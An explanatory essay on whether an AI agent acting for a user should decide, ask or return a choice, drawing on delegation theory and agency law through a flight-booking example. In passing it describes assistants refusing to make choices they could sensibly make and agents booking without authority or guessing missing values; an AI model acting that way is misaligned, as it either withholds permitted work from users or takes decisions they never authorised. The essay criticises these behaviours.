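# When an AI assistant should decide, ask, or leave the choice to the user

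## What it means to decide who decides

An AI agent is a system that takes actions with tools as well as answering questions. It can send an email, edit a calendar or buy a ticket. The person it acts for is its principal, usually the user who typed the request. Both terms come from the law. Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, describes agency law as the law of relationships in which a principal instructs an agent to act on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control, as a client does with a lawyer. OpenAI released its first AI agent, Operator, in January 2025, and it could book flights, among other tasks. Before starting a task, any such agent has to work out whether it or the user should decide whatever the request leaves open.

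Suppose a user has given an agent access to a travel site and a payment card, and types, "Book me a flight to London." The agent knows the date and departure city, but London has several airports and the user has not named one. Only the more expensive fares are refundable.

### Acting, asking and handing the choice back

An agent booking a flight to London can act by picking the 6 p.m. flight to Heathrow, paying, and reporting what it bought. It can ask which airport the user prefers and finish the booking once it has an answer. Or it can return the decision by listing a handful of flights with their prices and leaving the user to pick. Asking and returning the decision look alike on a screen, since both end with the agent waiting for a reply, but they differ in who then weighs departure times against fares. The agent does this after the user answers "Heathrow", while the user does it when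 given a list of flights.

*DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026), a set of test scenarios for AI agents, uses a slightly different list of responses: act, ask for permission, request a missing fact, or refuse. Refusal covers actions that the agent should not take for some other reason, such as harm, which is not a concern with a flight to London. The list has no separate entry for returning the decision to the user, although an assistant does this when it replies to a request with a page of options.

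These responses are less separate in practice than they sound, because an agent can look for the answer before deciding or asking. If the user's last six trips to London all ended at Heathrow, the booking history may be enough to choose the airport. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) makes the same point about office work, where a missing specification may be in the records of earlier orders or may have to come from the manager.

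An agent can also act first and then tell the user. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) includes this option in its definition of a "licensed" action. An action is licensed if, for every claim the request rests on, one of three things happens before the user loses the chance to object: the agent observes that the claim holds, the user settles it or approves the action as it stands, or the agent discloses it while the action can still be undone. Under that definition, an agent could book a refundable seat to Heathrow and say straight away that Gatwick was also possible. If the seat were non-refundable, telling the user after booking would be too late.

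### First-order and second-order decisions, and what they cost

A first-order decision is the choice itself, such as which flight to book. *Second-Order Decisions* (Sunstein and Ullmann-Margalit, 1998) uses the term "second-order decision" for the choice of a strategy for avoiding first-order decisions or making them easier. This is narrower than "a decision about a decision". Such strategies include following a rule and delegating to somebody else; the next section covers the full list.

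The user made a second-order decision by giving the job to an agent instead of opening the travel site. The agent then faces a version of the same problem because, as Sunstein and Ullmann-Margalit point out, a delegate can adopt second-order strategies of its own. It might follow a rule, such as always booking the cheapest refundable fare, or pass some of the choice back to the user. So when an agent chooses whether to act, ask or return the decision, it is also making a second-order decision, often without the user knowing.

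Decision costs are the time, effort and worry of reaching a decision. They include both the minutes a user spends reading fare conditions and the minutes the agent spends searching. The 1998 essay also counts boredom, anxiety and the regret people expect to feel afterwards among them.

Error costs are the harm that wrong decisions do, and they depend on the number, size and kind of errors. An error here is any outcome that falls short of the best one, by whatever standard is appropriate. Booking a 6 p.m. flight is a small error if the user would have preferred the one at seven, and landing on the wrong side of London is a bigger one. Losing the whole fare because a meeting moved is a different kind of error. A small mistake repeated on every trip may do more harm in a year than a single lost fare.

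The default is what happens if the user says nothing. If an agent writes "At noon I'll book the 6 p.m. flight to Heathrow unless you object," the default is to book, whereas if it writes "Shall I book the 6 p.m. flight to Heathrow?" the default is not to book. The two messages give the user nearly the same information, but a user who is in meetings all morning ends up with a ticket only if the agent sent the first one.

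### Why no response is neutral

Asking before buying a ticket can prevent a purchase the user doesn't want, but it also interrupts them. They have to recall the request, read the message and answer it, and the fare may go up in the meantime. Kolt notes that, in law, an agent can sometimes have a duty to seek clarification, but that doing so may burden the principal and undermine the value of delegating.

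There is also no natural end to the questions an agent could ask. The flight request leaves open the airport, fare type, airline, seat, luggage and whether a change of planes is acceptable. Kolt gives a much larger example, in which a user tells an agent to turn a $100,000 investment into $1 million on a retail web platform within a few months. That instruction does not specify the platform, the permitted transactions, the customers or how to market to them. If the agent stopped to ask about every gap, the user would end up running the business by answering its questions.

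Acting has the opposite problem. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) describes an agent about to call a tool without all the information the tool requires, such as a payroll adjustment with no amount given. If the agent guesses the amount, it implicitly makes a decision on the user's behalf. Similarly, in the flight example, the user sees a ticket to Gatwick and may never learn that the agent passed over Heathrow.

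Returning a decision to the user keeps them in control and is sometimes the most respectful course, but it can also burden them. *Second-Order Decisions* (Sunstein, 2023), a book chapter that reworks the 1998 essay, gives an example. For years Sunstein asked a friend where he would like to have lunch, thinking this was polite. One day the friend answered, "Why don't you decide?" He hated choosing restaurants, and Sunstein hadn't realized that the question was a small chore each time.

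*Choosing Not to Choose* (Sunstein, 2014) examines active choosing, in which an institution asks or requires people to choose for themselves. It argues that an institution that insists on this when people would rather not choose may well be acting paternalistically. The argument is about private and public institutions, but it also applies to AI assistants. An assistant that answers "Book me a flight" with twelve options gives the user back work they may have wanted to avoid. Another user could type the same words and be glad to see the options, and the assistant can't tell from the request alone which kind of user it has.

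### A missing fact and a missing permission

The agent in the example could send either of these messages:

- "Which London airport do you want?"
- "The only seat left on Friday evening costs £310 and is non-refundable. Shall I buy it?"

The airport message is an information question, because the agent lacks a fact or preference. The message about the £310 seat is a permission question, because the agent knows the flight, the price and the conditions but lacks the user's authorisation. Pochampally separates the two because permission can be missing when every fact is known, and because an agent that fails to notice a missing fact needs a different fix from one that fails to notice a missing permission. Information can also be missing when the user has given broad permission, as when they say "spend what you like, just get me there" without naming an airport.

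An agent may be able to find a missing fact in several places, such as past bookings or the address of a meeting in the user's calendar, but permission has to come from the user, either now or in something they said earlier. If the user has bought non-refundable fares on every previous trip, that is good evidence that they would agree to another. But the agent would only be predicting their consent, and the user may still expect to be asked before it spends £310 of their money.

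Giving an agent information it needs does not authorise it to act. *Authorization Closure Graph* (2026), which describes a checking layer for customer-service agents, gives the example of a customer who wants to cancel something. The customer's reason for cancelling supplies a value the agent needs but does not authorise the cancellation. Similarly, a user who answers "Heathrow" when asked which airport to use has not approved a £310 fare. The design also ties each approval to one exact action, carried out once, so if the fare rose to £312 between the user's "yes" and the purchase, the agent would have to ask again. This has some merit for a non-refundable purchase, but many users would probably find it tiresome to be asked again over £2.

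By saying "book", the user who wants to go to London clearly authorised booking in general, but it remains unclear whether that consent covers these particular terms. *HINTBench* (2026), a benchmark that classifies the ways in which an agent's run goes wrong, distinguishes two relevant failures. An agent that books a hotel when asked to compare hotels lacks authority for that whole class of action. An agent that is asked to book a hotel and does so without confirming the final price and cancellation policy has the authority to book but has skipped a step.

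The distinction between lacking a fact and lacking permission blurs when an instruction is ambiguous. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* quotes the American Law Institute's 1958 summary of agency law, under which an agent who "should realize the possibility of conflicting interpretations" of an instruction ordinarily has no authority to act on it. Read strictly, this means that an agent that notices "London" could mean Heathrow or Gatwick lacks both the fact and the permission to act, at least until it finds out more. The Institute's 2006 version, as Kolt presents it, seems to allow the agent more discretion, because it requires the agent to infer reasonably what the principal wants done. On that reading, six earlier trips to Heathrow might supply both the fact and the authority to act on it. They would do less to authorize the non-refundable fare, because that choice doesn't depend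 on what "London" means.

### Keeping both costs low

Sunstein and Ullmann-Margalit say, in what they call a somewhat crude generalisation, that rational people try to minimise the sum of decision costs and error costs. The later sections apply this test. Both matter, because an agent that only tried to avoid errors would ask about everything, while one that only tried to save effort would buy the first ticket it found.

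Small changes to the example change the answer. If the calendar shows a meeting ten minutes from Heathrow, the agent should act, because a question would take the user's attention and almost certainly change nothing. If the agent can't tell where in London the user is going, it should ask about the airport, because the question takes seconds to answer and may save an evening of travel across the city. If several flights differ by a few minutes and a few pounds, the agent should pick one. If every fare is three times the usual price, the agent would do better to return the decision to the user, who can judge faster and better whether the trip is worth that much, or whether a train or a later date would do. A later section puts numbers on these comparisons.

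The "sum" of these costs can only be a rough one. Sunstein's 2023 chapter stresses that there is no simple metric for comparing the various costs, which differ in kind: ten minutes of boredom, a lost fare and a feeling of guilt have no common unit. It also matters who bears the costs. An extra minute of searching by the agent may barely affect the user, while a minute spent answering a question takes up the user's own time. Counting the two minutes equally would lead the agent to ask too many questions.

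Responsibility is hard to add to the other costs. People sometimes want to make a decision themselves even when someone else would make it better, or hand it over even when someone else would make it worse. Sunstein accepts that a failure of responsibility might be called a cost, but says it is qualitatively different from the others. Someone booking a flight for an elderly parent may want to choose it themselves because they will feel responsible if the journey goes badly, and they would still have that reason if the assistant found a slightly better itinerary.

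The two costs also leave out learning. *Choosing Not to Choose* counts developing one's own preferences and values as a separate consideration in favour of active choosing. A traveller who never compares flights may not find out how much they would pay to avoid a 6 a.m. departure, and would then have less to tell the agent next time.

People may also simply want to make a choice themselves, or to decide when they will. In *Second-Order Agency*, Sunstein (2024) uses the title phrase to mean deciding whether and when to make one's own choices, and observes that many people value it highly. An agent could find the right flight every time, at no trouble to anyone, and still take this away from a user who wanted to look at the options first. If the user has said they want to pick their own flights, low total decision and error costs do not give the agent a reason to pick for them.

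## Strategies for making fewer decisions

Having an agent book a flight is one way to make fewer decisions. In a 1998 working paper, published in *Ethics* in 1999, Sunstein and Ullmann-Margalit list eight strategies: rules, presumptions, standards, routines, small steps, picking, delegation and heuristics. They intend the list to be complete, though the items overlap. A user can apply any of these strategies when instructing an agent, and so can the agent when doing the work.

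### Rules and presumptions

A rule settles all or nearly all cases in advance, as when a dieter rules out dessert or a legislature bans dogs from restaurants. Rules err because they cover some cases they shouldn't and miss some they should. The ban on dogs keeps out a police officer's bomb-sniffing German shepherd. Suppose a user tells an agent, "Never spend more than £200 without asking me." The agent will stop to ask about a £205 ticket home in a family emergency, but it can make five £190 purchases in an afternoon without asking.

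A presumption also fixes a course of action in advance, but a good enough reason can rebut it. For example, a driver might keep to the speed limit unless a life is at stake. This should produce fewer mistakes than a rigid rule, but it requires some judgment about what counts as a good enough reason. An agent applies a presumption when it books the user's usual airline unless something about the trip is a good reason not to.

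A presumption looks much like a rule with exceptions, and Sunstein and Ullmann-Margalit admit that the difference is subtle. A rule with exceptions has the form "Do X, except in circumstances A." A presumption has the form "Act on the assumption that P, unless and until circumstances A turn out to obtain." The two differ in practice only when someone doesn't know whether A obtains. Under the presumption they can go ahead, but under the rule they have no justification either for doing X or for not doing it.

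AI agents often have to act on an instruction without knowing whether an exception applies. Suppose the instruction is "Buy the cheapest fare, except when the client hasn't confirmed the meeting," and the calendar doesn't show whether the client has confirmed. The agent has to search the user's email or ask before it can buy. If the instruction had been "Assume meetings will go ahead unless you hear otherwise," the agent could have bought the cheap fare at once. In everyday English, it is often unclear whether the agent must find out or can assume a default. "No flights before eight unless it's for a client" could mean either, and the user who typed it probably never considered what should happen when the agent can't tell who the meeting is with.

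An agent that proceeds on a presumption can still cause harm if the presumption is wrong. If it assumes that meetings will go ahead, the fare is lost whenever a client has cancelled by phone, so the choice of presumption matters. The presumption of innocence and "better safe than sorry" are both rules for which way to err when the facts are unclear. An agent could likewise presume that the user has not agreed to a non-refundable purchase until they say so, and continue arranging the rest of the trip without buying the ticket.

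Courts rely heavily on presumptions to fill gaps in contracts. They can base a presumption on what most parties would have wanted or on what the particular parties would have wanted. The second approach takes more work but should be more accurate. Similarly, an agent choosing a seat for a traveller who hasn't stated a preference can go by what travellers generally like or by what this traveller's past bookings suggest.

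### Standards, routines and heuristics

A ban on "excessive" speed is a standard. It guides the decision, but whoever applies it must still judge which speeds are excessive. "Ask me about anything important" is also a standard, and an agent that receives it must work out what is important each time. Vagueness can be useful. Judges refuse to put a percentage on "beyond a reasonable doubt," partly because one figure would not suit every crime and every defendant. But a standard can turn into a rule in practice. Officials may decide that any speed over 60 miles an hour is excessive, and an agent may settle on treating anything over £100 as important, which would leave the user subject to a rule they had never seen.

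A routine resembles a habit but is more deliberate. For example, a forgetful person might lock the office door every time they leave, even if they'll be back in a few minutes, and accept the occasional wasted effort. Sunstein and Ullmann-Margalit count respect for precedent as a routine, because judges usually follow earlier decisions without asking whether they were correct. An assistant that remembers past trips does something similar when it books the same hotel again. This stops working when the reason for the earlier choice no longer applies, for example if the user stayed there only for a conference in the building.

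Heuristics are mental shortcuts, such as voting by party in a local election without knowing anything about the candidates. Sunstein and Ullmann-Margalit argue that a heuristic can be fully rational if it gives fairly good results for little effort, although researchers often study heuristics as sources of irrationality. An agent might book the first hotel within a mile that guests rate above four stars. Its mistakes would at least be predictable. For example, it would pass over every new hotel that has no reviews yet.

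### Small steps and picking

Taking small steps means making a narrow, reversible decision now and leaving the larger question for later. For example, Jane might live with Robert before deciding whether to marry him. The essay cites computer experiments by the psychologist Dietrich Dörner, who asked people to solve the problems of a simulated region with measures such as drilling wells and immunising children. Most participants eventually caused calamities because they didn't foresee how one intervention would affect everything else. The few who succeeded took small, reversible steps. An agent takes a small step when it drafts an email without sending it, or puts a fare on hold for a day.

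Small steps can add up to a bad result, as when a smoker decides about one cigarette at a time. In his 2023 revision of the essay, Sunstein adds that small steps also favour the status quo. For example, a court that tackles discrimination case by case may let unjust practices continue in the meantime. Similarly, an agent that only drafts replies and holds fares leaves the user with many unfinished tasks, and some of the fares will expire.

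Picking means taking an option without having a reason to prefer it. The idea comes from "Picking and Choosing," a 1977 paper by Ullmann-Margalit and the philosopher Sidney Morgenbesser. Sunstein's *Picking vs. Choosing* quotes their definition of choosing, in which taking one of several alternatives "is determined by the differences in one's preferences over them." A person whose preferences are symmetrical has no such differences and can only pick. In *Opting*, an essay from the mid-1980s, Ullmann-Margalit gives the example of taking one sweet from a bowl of identical ones. She warns that picking is not the same as deciding something trivial, because reasons can also balance when a great deal is at stake.

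An agent can easily confuse balanced reasons with low stakes. If two flights leave five minutes apart at the same price, it can pick either one. But a user torn between two job offers may not be indifferent between them. *AI-assisted rational decision-making* (Villiger, 2026) separates options that someone ranks equally, where a random pick is rational, from options that are "on a par," where none is better but they aren't equal either. When options are on a par, the person has to commit to one and thereby create a reason for it. An AI system can help them think, but it can't make the commitment for them, even if, as Villiger generously assumes, it draws correct conclusions from all the relevant data.

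Swanepoel and Corks (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Agency*, reach a similar view by looking at how machines break ties. In some systems several neural networks vote, and an odd number of networks prevents a tie between two possible answers. This works for deciding whether a tumour is benign, but not for someone torn between philosophy and the trapeze, an example they take from the philosopher Ruth Chang. Chang suggests that this person could make a secret love of sequins their reason for choosing the trapeze. Voting networks are a poor model of today's conversational assistants, but the argument doesn't depend on the mechanism, because an assistant that picks a career for someone still breaks the tie without giving them any reason to care about the result.

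*Non-Reasoned Decision-Making* (Stone, 2014) lists picking, randomising, deferring and judging as options when reasons run out. The 1998 essay notes that people sometimes pick because a decision is so large that they don't want to be responsible for it, and mentions delegation as an alternative.

### Who does the thinking, and when

Delegating means handing a decision to someone else, whose role can range from being consulted to having full authority. Delegation goes wrong when the delegate is incompetent or wants something different from the person delegating. An AI agent can also delegate, for example by passing a hotel search to another agent.

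Sunstein and Ullmann-Margalit sort the strategies by how much thought each requires before a choice comes up and how much at the moment of choice.

| | Little thought beforehand | Much thought beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| **Little thought at the time** | Low-Low: picking, small steps, various heuristics, some standards | High-Low: rules, presumptions, some standards, routines |
| **Much thought at the time** | Low-High: delegation | High-High: Hamlet, characters in Henry James novels, dysfunctional governments |

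Few decisions should fall in the High-High cell, though Sunstein allows in his revision that leaving a marriage or starting a war may justify heavy deliberation at both stages. "Low" and "high" refer to the total burden, which may fall on different people.

An assistant that always asks is Low-High because the user does little thinking in advance but has to think through each decision when it comes up. The user ends up doing the work they tried to delegate. An assistant that never asks is Low-Low for the user, who does little thinking at either stage, however hard the assistant works. The whole risk is then that the assistant makes errors. If the assistant simply takes the first option it finds, the arrangement is Low-Low for both of them.

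A written permission list is a High-Low strategy because the user spends an evening thinking about amounts, recipients and exceptions, and very little time after that. *Toward a Science of Intent* (2026) proposes a formal version called a delegation envelope, the set of actions that meet four kinds of condition: semantic, evidentiary, procedural and institutional. The agent acts inside the envelope, must ask at the boundary, and must escalate or abstain outside it. Often the agent can't be certain that an action meets the conditions, so the paper adds a version in which the agent may act if the probability that all of them hold reaches a threshold. The threshold for a severe action is at least as high as for a mild one, so an agent that is 80% sure might be allowed to choose a seat but not to transfer money. This makes the list less mechanical than "High-Low" suggests, because somebody has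 to set the thresholds and the agent has to estimate a probability each time.

Case-by-case judgment is also Low-High, but the agent does most of the thinking and the user answers only the questions it considers worth asking. If the agent judges well, the user has very little to do. But the user can't read through the agent's judgments in advance, as they could a list.

Policies can also move from one cell to another. If someone writes twelve careful rules and still gets a message about every purchase, their policy has ended up in High-High. Sunstein and Ullmann-Margalit describe the same shift in people who make a resolution and then can't stick to it.

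### When to delegate

Delegation is worth considering when a suitable, trustworthy delegate is available and there is some reason for the person not to decide alone. It is better than a rule if the person can't devise a workable rule with reasonable effort and the delegate would make better decisions. Few people could write down a rule for choosing a restaurant for visiting clients, but a competent assistant could probably find a decent one. Delegation is also preferable if the person struggles with temptation or outside pressure, or wants to avoid responsibility for the outcome.

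A rule is better than delegating if people need to plan around the decision, or if no trustworthy delegate exists. It is also better if the person is confident that they can write an accurate rule with little effort and that it will hold in practice. For example, "Pay the electricity bill on the first of the month" needs no judgment, so an agent's judgment would add nothing.

It is less clear whether delegating is better than taking small steps. A slow delegate may increase the total time and effort spent on a decision, but people may have more confidence in the result. Small steps are better when nobody, including the delegate, has the necessary information, or when circumstances are changing quickly. Someone considering a move to Lisbon can ask an assistant about rents and visas, but they would learn more about whether they'd like living there by renting a flat for a month.

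The essay treats fairness as a separate concern. A parent who leaves a child's alcohol problem entirely to the other parent shifts a burden that nobody should have to bear alone. Handing the problem to an AI assistant would spare the other parent, but the first parent would still be abdicating responsibility.

### Three complications

Delegates differ in the second-order strategies they choose. Tax authorities prefer to issue rules, while the US National Labor Relations Board has tended to proceed case by case. So a person who delegates a decision may also be delegating the choice of how to make it, without noticing.

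*Who Chooses How Preferences Are Aggregated?* (2026) tested AI models that made recommendations to groups, using two rules for combining the members' preferences. One rule adds up everybody's ratings, and the other protects the least satisfied member. When given a rule, every model found the correct winner on every trial. When left to choose the procedure themselves, Claude and Qwen shifted towards the results of the adding-up rule in both experiments, while GPT shifted away from them in one and barely changed in the other. Competence doesn't explain this difference, since all the models could follow either rule. A user who asks an assistant to find a restaurant for six friends is also letting it decide how much weight to give one vegetarian's objection.

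A delegate may also fail to serve the person who appointed it, which economists call a principal-agent problem. That person can limit the delegate to giving advice, keep the power to overrule it, or end the arrangement. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) gives a reason to doubt that limiting it to advice is enough. The paper draws on the economists Aghion and Tirole, who distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, which goes to whoever controls the information and takes the initiative. For example, an assistant that only recommends flights still selects which ones the user sees and in what order.

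People can therefore go from consulting an AI to delegating to it without ever deciding to. *The social consequences of AI delegation* (2026) suggests detecting this change by measuring how often people follow an AI recommendation that conflicts with their earlier view or with expert advice. Researchers could also check whether people search less, spend less time considering the options and ask for fewer second opinions.

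How closely a delegate's values must match the user's depends on how much the user hands over. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) proves that when a person and an AI system face the same distribution of problems, delegating everything is justified only if their values match almost perfectly, even if the system is more capable. Few users delegate everything. Someone who hands over only their flight bookings needs an agent that agrees with them about whether saving £40 is worth getting up at four in the morning, but it doesn't need to share their views on unrelated matters such as raising children.

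Finally, deciding whether to delegate and to whom takes effort, sometimes more than delegating saves. With an AI assistant, this work includes comparing products, connecting a calendar and a payment card, and learning what the assistant does badly. That is probably worthwhile for someone who flies every week but not for someone who flies once a year.

### Responsibility and planning

The 1998 essay qualifies the aim of minimising decision and error costs in two ways. The first is that people may want to avoid responsibility even for decisions they would have got right. Jean Bodin, the sixteenth-century political theorist, defended independent judges partly because a monarch could leave necessary but unpopular decisions to them. A manager might want an assistant to turn down meeting requests for a similar reason, although colleagues may not accept that the assistant was responsible.

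The other qualification is that rules help people plan. Even if perfect case-by-case decisions took no effort, other people couldn't plan around them, which is one reason property and criminal law consist largely of rules. If an agent judged every meeting invitation perfectly, colleagues still wouldn't know whether to propose nine o'clock, but they would if its rule were "no meetings before ten." Users plan too, and might reasonably accept a few unnecessary questions to be sure that the agent will always ask before it spends money. So there is some reason to have fixed rules about when to ask, even if agents become very good at judging.

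### Following AI advice as a form of delegation

*Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (Benk and Sokol, 2026) treats asking an AI system for advice and acting on it as a form of delegation too. Much of the research on such advice is about trust calibration, which means matching users' trust to how trustworthy the system actually is. Benk and Sokol object that this only checks whether the system is fit to be delegated to, when the person might have done better to follow a rule, take a small step or wait.

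They distinguish three levels at which an AI system could help: the choice among the available options, the strategy for choosing, and the structure of the decision, meaning its goals, alternatives and criteria. In the London example, "Heathrow or Gatwick?" is about the choice, "Should I always take the cheapest refundable fare?" is about strategy, and "Does this meeting have to be in person?" is about structure. If the meeting could be held remotely, the trip is unnecessary even if the agent picks the right airport.

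Their example is a hiker at a fork in the trail, in fog, with a thunderstorm approaching. An AI tool correctly measures the left path as shorter and recommends it for that reason. But the path has no trees for shelter, and the hiker slips on the wet ground and suffers a head injury. The hiker was right to trust the tool's measurement, but that trust did not prevent the accident.

Benk and Sokol conclude that trust calibration suits only "small-world" problems, where the possible states and outcomes are known, or could be, even if their probabilities aren't yet. In "large-world" problems, people don't know all the outcomes, or sometimes even their own goals, and can't simply look them up. There is then no correct answer to judge the advice against and no settled list of options. The standard for judging advice may also change, because advice can change what people want. Villiger describes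 how a film recommendation service could do this, making its predictions more accurate by showing someone the same kind of film until they come to like it.

One objection the paper considers is that most people would find it absurd to call the hiker's decision a success, however sound the reasoning behind it. Benk and Sokol treat this as a psychological obstacle to their proposal, and for a single hike they seem to be right, since good decisions sometimes end badly. But a high rate of head injuries over a hundred hikes would be evidence that the reasoning was flawed, so outcomes still matter when assessing decisions.

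Another objection is that trust calibration just needs better mathematics. Guo and colleagues (2024) offer a mathematical model that assumes known utilities, rational updating on evidence and an optimal benchmark. Benk and Sokol reply that these assumptions fail in a large world. This is a fair criticism of that model, but it doesn't show that every account of calibrated trust needs the same assumptions. People form reasonable views of their doctors and financial advisers over many years, for example, without learning the correct answer in each case.

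Hullman and colleagues (2025) find that experiments on AI-assisted decisions often leave the decision problem underspecified, which supports Benk and Sokol. But Hullman and colleagues also conclude that a study without a framework based on utilities should count as mainly descriptive. Benk and Sokol object that this rules out the most interesting settings. Researchers can still study those settings, but they would have no standard for saying that people decided badly. Benk and Sokol propose judging decisions by whether their structure reflects the person's goals and whether the strategy was appropriate. They don't show how to measure either, and their paper contains no experiment.

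"Only" seems too strong. The hiker mistakenly used a reliable answer about distance to settle a question about safety, which could be called badly calibrated trust in a broader sense. Ill-defined problems also contain well-defined parts. An assistant can be right or wrong about rents in Lisbon, for example, even though nobody can calculate whether to move there. And if assistants start helping people work out their goals, as Benk and Sokol would like, users will have to judge how far to trust that help. Their argument is more convincing as a point about what calibrated trust leaves out, because a user can know exactly how reliable an answer is and still have asked the wrong question.

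## When people would rather not choose

Some people delegate a decision because they expect someone else to make it better, while others could make it well themselves but don't want to. In 2014 the legal scholar Cass Sunstein defended their wish not to choose in *Choosing Not to Choose* and a shorter essay, *Requiring Active Choosing is a Form of Paternalism*.

### Why insisting on a choice can be paternalistic

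People may prefer not to choose because they are busy, lack information, or know that they tend to be too optimistic. They may find the subject painful, as with organ donation or end-of-life care, or want to avoid blaming themselves later. Some pay others to choose for them. Others have never said that they would rather not choose, but would say so if asked.

Sunstein distinguishes choosing not to choose, which means having someone else choose, from not choosing at all. A person who puts off a decision or wants to keep their options open hasn't asked anyone to decide for them. So an assistant that gets no answer to "Heathrow or Gatwick?" can't assume that the user wants it to pick, because they may still be thinking about it.

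Sunstein considers an institution paternalistic when it doubts that people's choices will promote their welfare and tries to influence or change those choices for their own good. Deciding not to choose is itself a choice, so requiring people to choose can be paternalistic too. For example, an employer might make new staff pick a pension plan because it thinks picking is good for them, although they would prefer a default. Sunstein calls this choice-requiring paternalism.

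The usual objections to paternalism also apply to making people choose. John Stuart Mill argued that individuals know their own circumstances far better than outsiders do. If so, someone who expects to choose a bad pension plan, and would rather have a specialist's default, presumably knows best about that too. Other critics appeal to autonomy and say that people are entitled to run their own lives, even badly. A person who lets somebody else choose their insurance is exercising that right, and an institution that refuses to let them isn't obviously treating them with more respect.

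Whether demanding a choice is paternalistic depends on the reason for demanding it. A state that makes drivers say whether they will donate their organs is trying to help other people, so its demand isn't paternalistic, even if drivers dislike it. An assistant that asks which airport the user wants because it doesn't know isn't being paternalistic either. But a developer is being paternalistic if it has an assistant refuse to select a savings account, when the assistant could select a sensible one, on the grounds that users ought to engage with their finances. A developer that has the assistant ask only to avoid complaints is also at fault, but for protecting itself rather than for paternalism.

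Sunstein accepts that choice-requiring paternalism may sometimes be justified. People may decline to choose because they don't know that the default is bad for them, because a recent choice went wrong, or because they notice the effort of learning about a subject and overlook the long-term benefit. But he sees no general reason to think that people are worse at deciding whether to choose than at making other choices. Since people tend to be overconfident, those who doubt their own judgment may be unusually likely to be right. He also cites Simona Botti and Christopher Hsee, who found that people often underestimate how much time choosing takes and exaggerate what they gain from it. Another study he cites, by Jeffrey Brown and colleagues, gives his view less support, since it found more regret among people who went with a default than among those who chose actively.

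He also allows that handing over some decisions may mean giving up one's freedom. Selling oneself into slavery is the extreme case, and voting, religion and the choice of a spouse may be other examples.

### "Do you want to pick, or shall I?"

Sunstein recommends a compromise called simplified active choosing, in which an institution asks people to choose but lets them take a default instead. For example, a phone company might ask customers whether they want to choose their own settings or use the ones that work best for people like them. He calls this libertarian paternalism because people can opt out of choosing, whereas requiring them to choose is nonlibertarian. Simplified active choosing also puts less pressure on people than a default that applies unless they object.

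An assistant offers simplified active choosing when it asks, "Do you want to pick, or shall I?" Sunstein points out that even this question burdens some people, who don't want to decide whether to decide. He also concedes that active choosing needs a default for people who don't answer.

In *Choosing Not to Choose*, Sunstein favours a default when the matter is complex and unfamiliar and whoever sets it is trustworthy. He favours active choosing when people's preferences differ, when they know the subject, when they would learn something useful by choosing, or when they have reason to distrust whoever would choose for them.

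These conditions make some cases easy. A user setting up a new router probably can't tell one encryption setting from another, and nearly everyone wants the same thing from encryption, so the assistant should just choose. When a user is buying a birthday present for their sister, tastes vary and the user knows her better than the assistant does, so the assistant should at least offer the user the choice. Choosing health insurance is harder because plans are complex and unfamiliar, yet people's medical needs and budgets differ. The assistant could ask about those and then recommend a plan.

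The conditions also apply differently to an assistant that knows the user. Differences between people are a problem for an employer setting one default for all its staff, but less so for an assistant with years of one person's purchases to go on. *Affording Choice*, Doerfler's review of Sunstein's book-length version of the argument, says personalised defaults could overcome this problem and keep up with changing tastes. Familiarity may even favour letting the assistant choose. Users know which toothpaste they like, but an assistant that has ordered it ten times can choose it too. But distrust matters more, because data about what someone wants can also be used to predict the most they would pay.

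Users can't sensibly answer "Shall I choose for you?" without some idea of what the assistant would pick. "I'd book the 6 p.m. to Heathrow for £140. Shall I, or do you want to see the others?" takes slightly longer to read, but it lets users judge whether choosing for themselves is worth the effort.

### What people give up to keep control

Sunstein suggests that the strongest reason for making people choose what they buy may be that nobody can reliably predict their choices. If a bookseller knew for certain that a customer would want every new Stephen King novel, it could send each one and charge for it. *Choosing Not to Choose* reports that most, but not all, of the people he surveyed rejected this kind of "predictive shopping." According to Doerfler, Harvard undergraduates overwhelmingly said yes to a system that would detect when household goods had run out and buy more, but a nationally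 representative sample was far less receptive, as were people from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs.

Sunstein thought the students might be more comfortable with the technology because they were young, or might especially dislike shopping for household goods. Doerfler suggests instead that they were richer. He cites a Federal Reserve study in which 47% of Americans either couldn't cover a $400 emergency expense or would have to borrow or sell something to do so. People in that position have to think about the timing of even a $20 purchase. If Doerfler is right, some people who rejected predictive shopping may not value choosing for its own sake, and might accept an assistant that checked their bank balance before buying.

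Experiments with real money give firmer evidence that people value control. In *The Control Premium* (Owens, Grossman and Fackler, 2014), participants bet on either themselves or a partner answering a quiz question correctly. They first looked at each question for fifteen seconds and estimated the chance that they or their partner would get it right. Then, with their estimates on the screen, they chose between pairs of bets that each paid $20 for a correct answer (Owens, Grossman and Fackler, 2012, an earlier version of the paper).

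If participants in the published study had only wanted money, they would have taken the bet they gave the higher estimate, which would have meant betting on themselves 56.4% of the time. They did so 64.9% of the time. The average participant was willing to give up 8% to 15% of their expected earnings to keep control. Overconfidence doesn't explain this, because the comparison uses the participants' own estimates. But people varied a great deal. In the 2012 version, the most common premium for control was zero, more than a quarter of participants had a positive one, and some were averse to control.

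Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2013), in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, studied a situation closer to delegation. Each of 69 principals could run a project herself or let an agent run it. Whoever ran it chose between two versions of the project and paid for effort that raised the chance of success. In most rounds, one version was better for the principal and the other was better for the agent. The principal set the minimum effort the agent had to make for her to give up control.

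In one round, a successful project paid the principal 220 points if she ran it and chose her preferred version, and 190 if the agent ran it and chose his. A failed project paid her 100. An effort level of *E* gave an *E*% chance of success and cost *E*²/100 points. A principal who cared only about her average earnings would choose an effort of 60, which would earn her an average of 136 points after the cost of effort. She should delegate if the agent's effort was at least 40, since a 40% chance of 190 points and a 60% chance of 100 also average 136. If she refused to delegate unless the agent's effort was at least 50, she would be requiring an average of 145 points to give up control, so she would be valuing control at nine points.

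A principal might also be reluctant to delegate because she disliked the risks. To account for this, Bartling and colleagues later showed principals the gambles their own decisions had produced, without saying where the gambles came from, and asked what certain payment they would accept instead of each. On average, principals valued the gambles from delegating 16.7% more than those from keeping control, although their earlier decisions had implied they were indifferent between them. The difference measures what they would pay for control itself. It was positive for 83% of principals and roughly doubled when the stakes doubled.

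Principals valued control less when their interests conflicted more with the agent's. This suggests that users might want to make decisions themselves even if an assistant shared their goals. It doesn't mean that people should trust an agent who wants something different, because the measure leaves out control's effect on earnings.

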